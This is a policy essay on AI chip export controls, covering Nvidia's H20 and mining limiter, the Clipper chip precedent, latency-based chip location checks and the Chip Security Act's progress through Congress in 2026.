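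An export limit enforced the same way would probably do worse. Nvidia published code that removed the mining limit even though it wanted the limit to hold. As the theory of damaged goods predicts, a firm that is barred from selling the full version abroad has less reason to protect the limit. A Chinese AI company would also gain far more than a miner from removing the limit, since a fully restored H20 would do as much arithmetic as six or seven capped ones. However, the mining limit was harder to enforce than an export cap, because it had to slow one kind of calculation while games ran at full speed, whereas a cap like the H20's slows all arithmetic.

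Criminals also targeted people who wanted to remove the limiter, offering fake unlocking programs that installed malware. The hacking group Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met its demands.

### The H20 and the Clipper chip

Nvidia built the mining limiter openly, but China's cyberspace regulator suspected the company of hiding "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20. The regulator summoned Nvidia over the matter in July 2025, weeks after Washington had agreed to let sales of the chip resume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

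Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the chip, but the idea of building controls into exported chips was already public. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a physicist, had told Reuters that spring that he wanted a law to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the tracking legislation fuelled the Chinese concerns.

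Nvidia answered with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post in English and Chinese. In it, Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features, without naming China or the H20, but mostly argued against adding them. It pointed out that its chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a hidden way to turn them off would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them, and Nvidia thought it would be perverse to create such a flaw on purpose.

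The main precedent for security features inside chips was the Clipper chip, which the NSA designed and the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, far stronger than the 40-bit keys allowed in exported software. Two government agencies were each to hold half of a copy of the key, so that police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. Engineers call this key escrow.

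Export-grade encryption and the Clipper chip were both meant to let the US government keep eavesdropping. Export-grade keys were weak against any attacker, while Clipper was meant to be secure against everyone except those who held copies of its keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could bypass this key escrow and keep the strong encryption, so criminals could have evaded the eavesdropping. Privacy advocates also objected, few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

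The comparison is a good argument against a kill switch, because anyone who obtained the secret that controls the switch could disable every chip. It does not apply to a capped chip, which contains no such secret.

Nvidia's denial could not settle whether the H20 had hidden functions. A customer can measure how fast the chip does arithmetic, but no test can prove that it has no hidden functions, and TETRA's customers had trusted a stated key length that turned out to be false.

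### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia's post made an exception for optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's location finder. The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips verify that the chips had not gone to forbidden countries, and its supporters argue that the bill needs nothing more than this kind of software. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga were among the sponsors of a House version.

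The favoured method for checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. Satellite navigation would not work, because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls. Suppose a customer in Kuala Lumpur has bought a thousand chips, and a trusted server in the city sends one of them a request. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that Nvidia built into it, which proves the chip's identity.

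No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives two milliseconds after the signal is sent, the round trip is at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the sender. A reply from a chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away, would take more than 12 milliseconds. The chip's owner could make it look further away by delaying the reply, but could not make it look nearer.

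Signals in real networks travel slower than light, which makes the location estimate less precise. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Either would be accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

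It would also be cheap. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the software update would cost less than $1 million, and 100 to 500 servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, one American smuggling prosecution involved hardware worth $2.5 billion.

An owner can get around the check, however, by disconnecting a chip from the network. Investigators would then know where to look but not where the chip went. The check also would not affect Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, because those chips are where they should be. In ChinaTalk's count of China's computing power, rented chips supplied more than twice as much as smuggled ones.

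Location checks would not strengthen the cap on a chip that Nvidia may lawfully sell to China. They are an alternative to weakening chips, because they let the maker sell a full-performance chip and then verify that it stays with the approved buyer.

#### The bill's progress in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. Commerce could choose among several methods, including visits to the buyer's site.

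*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone who says they have no legal background, points out that the act requires only "periodic" inspections. A buyer who knows the date can move chips back before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice. The objection seems right, and a similar problem arose in the 1990s, when the Chinese government chose the dates of American visits to computer buyers.

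In July, senators put the Act and two other export-control measures into a package of changes to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed for the plan, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but the two chambers still have to vote on it.

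#### Whether it can work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalls the private reaction of Nvidia's own representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

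Nvidia itself has since undercut the industry's argument. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang faced House investigators, Nvidia said that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the software, but gave no date for the requirement. BIS will use the records in audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold.

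The change followed the Megaspeed investigation and the scandal over Huang's affair with an executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written statement, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect smuggling but argued that no company could stop it alone.

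A compulsory tool no longer fits the exception in Nvidia's 2025 post, which covered optional software. But customers still know about the tool, and it does not turn anything off. The Act should also not be read to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area), according to a clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft left more invasive features, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study, so opponents can reasonably worry about what Congress might add.

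#### What buyers would think

Opponents also warn that foreign customers who dislike tracking will turn to Huawei. Supporters answer that the realistic alternative to tracking is a broader ban. They argue that if Washington can't tell which Malaysian buyers pass chips to China, it will restrict sales to all of Malaysia, and honest customers there will look elsewhere anyway.

The licensing rule of November 2026 for five countries, including Malaysia, offers an early test. Richard Rudometkin sells Nvidia servers there for an American reseller, International Computer Concepts. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he complained that the rule risked "vilifying an entire region" and delayed customers who had already passed screening by putting them through another layer of checks, but he would gladly install the tracking software if it helped them get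 approval. One salesman is thin evidence, and his customers might see it differently.

### Rewarding secure chips

A government could also make export limits depend on whether a chip has such features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress published on rebuilding.tech, suggested this for an exemption that let firms in many countries each import up to 1,700 H100s, or equivalent chips, a year without a licence. Smugglers can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, so a per-firm limit does little to stop them.

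Burga proposed to cut the allowance to 200 in countries where diversion seemed likely, and to keep it at 1,700 for chips that BIS had certified as secure. At first, a location check would be enough for certification. Later, certification might require that a chip's links slow down or its operating licence lapse when somebody moves it to a forbidden country. The chipmaker would have to prove that the features worked and resisted tampering.

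Burga's plan would let chipmakers gain sales by making their chips harder to misuse, rather than by weakening them to stay under a performance threshold. He cites a 2016 rule that exempts sensitive data from export restrictions if the owner encrypts it strongly enough. Twenty years earlier, American rules had rewarded companies for using weak encryption.

Burga argued that the plan carried little risk because it only tightened the existing rules, so the limit would be no looser than before if smugglers defeated the features. That argument holds for this plan, but not for one that relaxed controls in return for security features. He would not use the features to justify sales to China or Russia, because a determined state that had the chips might remove them.

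The exemption he wanted to amend was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025, so the proposal would now need a different legal basis. Under January's conditions, H200 exports depend on how buyers behave, not on any feature of the chip.

### Comparing chips with FREAK and Logjam

Opponents of these measures often cite the encryption failures of the 1990s. FREAK and Logjam let an attacker force two modern systems into an old export mode. This was possible because the weak mode was part of a shared standard, browsers and servers negotiated the mode automatically without users' knowledge, and the mode stayed in place after the export rule ended.

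| Condition | Capped chip | Location check | Remote off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mode in a shared standard | No | Possibly, if every chip has it | Yes, if every chip has it |
| Automatic negotiation | No | No, the chip replies but works as before | Close to it, since the chip obeys a remote message |
| Users who did not know | No | No, if the law requires openness | Only if the maker hides it |
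| Kept after the rule ended | Yes, but only the owner loses | Likely | Likely |

The comparison hardly fits a capped chip, because the chip's slowness doesn't spread to other chips or help an attacker. The buyer can see the reduced speed in the data sheet. DeepSeek was still using H800s two years after their sale ended, so the weakness did outlast the rule that led to it, but it harmed no third party.

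It fits security features better. The Act would cover only exported chips, but a chipmaker might prefer to sell one version everywhere, as some software companies did when they sold their weaker encryption to Americans too. A feature meant for buyers in Malaysia could then end up in the servers of American hospitals.

A location check would create a security risk only if its code had a flaw. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the check would use signing functions that chips already have and could not reveal what a chip is computing. It would need no new hardware, but it would add code and servers that someone must protect for years, even if they seem harmless, as SSL 2 did to the operators who left it on.

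An off switch is the nearest equivalent to a 512-bit key, because it would be dangerous from the first day. An attacker who controlled it could stop thousands of chips at once, however well their owners had protected them. Burga's expiring licences would avoid part of this danger if the chip could check them without a network connection, because an attacker would have no message to send. An attacker with the signing key could still issue false licences, and a fault in the checking code could shut down working chips.

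Whether these features could be removed later would depend on where the maker put them. An update could delete a location check from software, though scans for DROWN found that many operators leave old functions running. A check built into the silicon would stay for the life of the chip, but chips wear out and become obsolete faster than TETRA radios, which limits how long the problem could last.

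### Trust and separate standards

Security features could do lasting harm even if nobody ever attacked them. The H20 is the clearest case. Chinese customers had bought the chip by the million, and a suspicion without published evidence helped to turn them away. The harm could spread to countries on better terms with Washington. Chatham House advises American allies and middle powers to be careful about relying for their security on AI technology they don't control, and links the growth of national AI programmes to this worry. Changes in American policy would give these countries enough reason to worry even without tracking, so it will be hard to tell how much a location check adds.

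Standards could also split. If Washington required location checks on advanced chips and Beijing forbade them, no maker could sell the same product in both markets. Chinese developers are already adapting their software to Huawei's chips. A complete split would force developers who wanted to reach both markets to write and test their software twice. It would also reduce Nvidia's influence over how the rest of the world programs AI, an influence Huang considers one of America's main advantages. There is little evidence yet that security features are causing this shift, rather than shortages and the fear of being cut off.

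Foster intends to go further than the Act. He told MIT Technology Review in November that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before they could connect. Such a law would give foreign buyers a concrete reason for the fear that the Chinese regulator raised about the H20.
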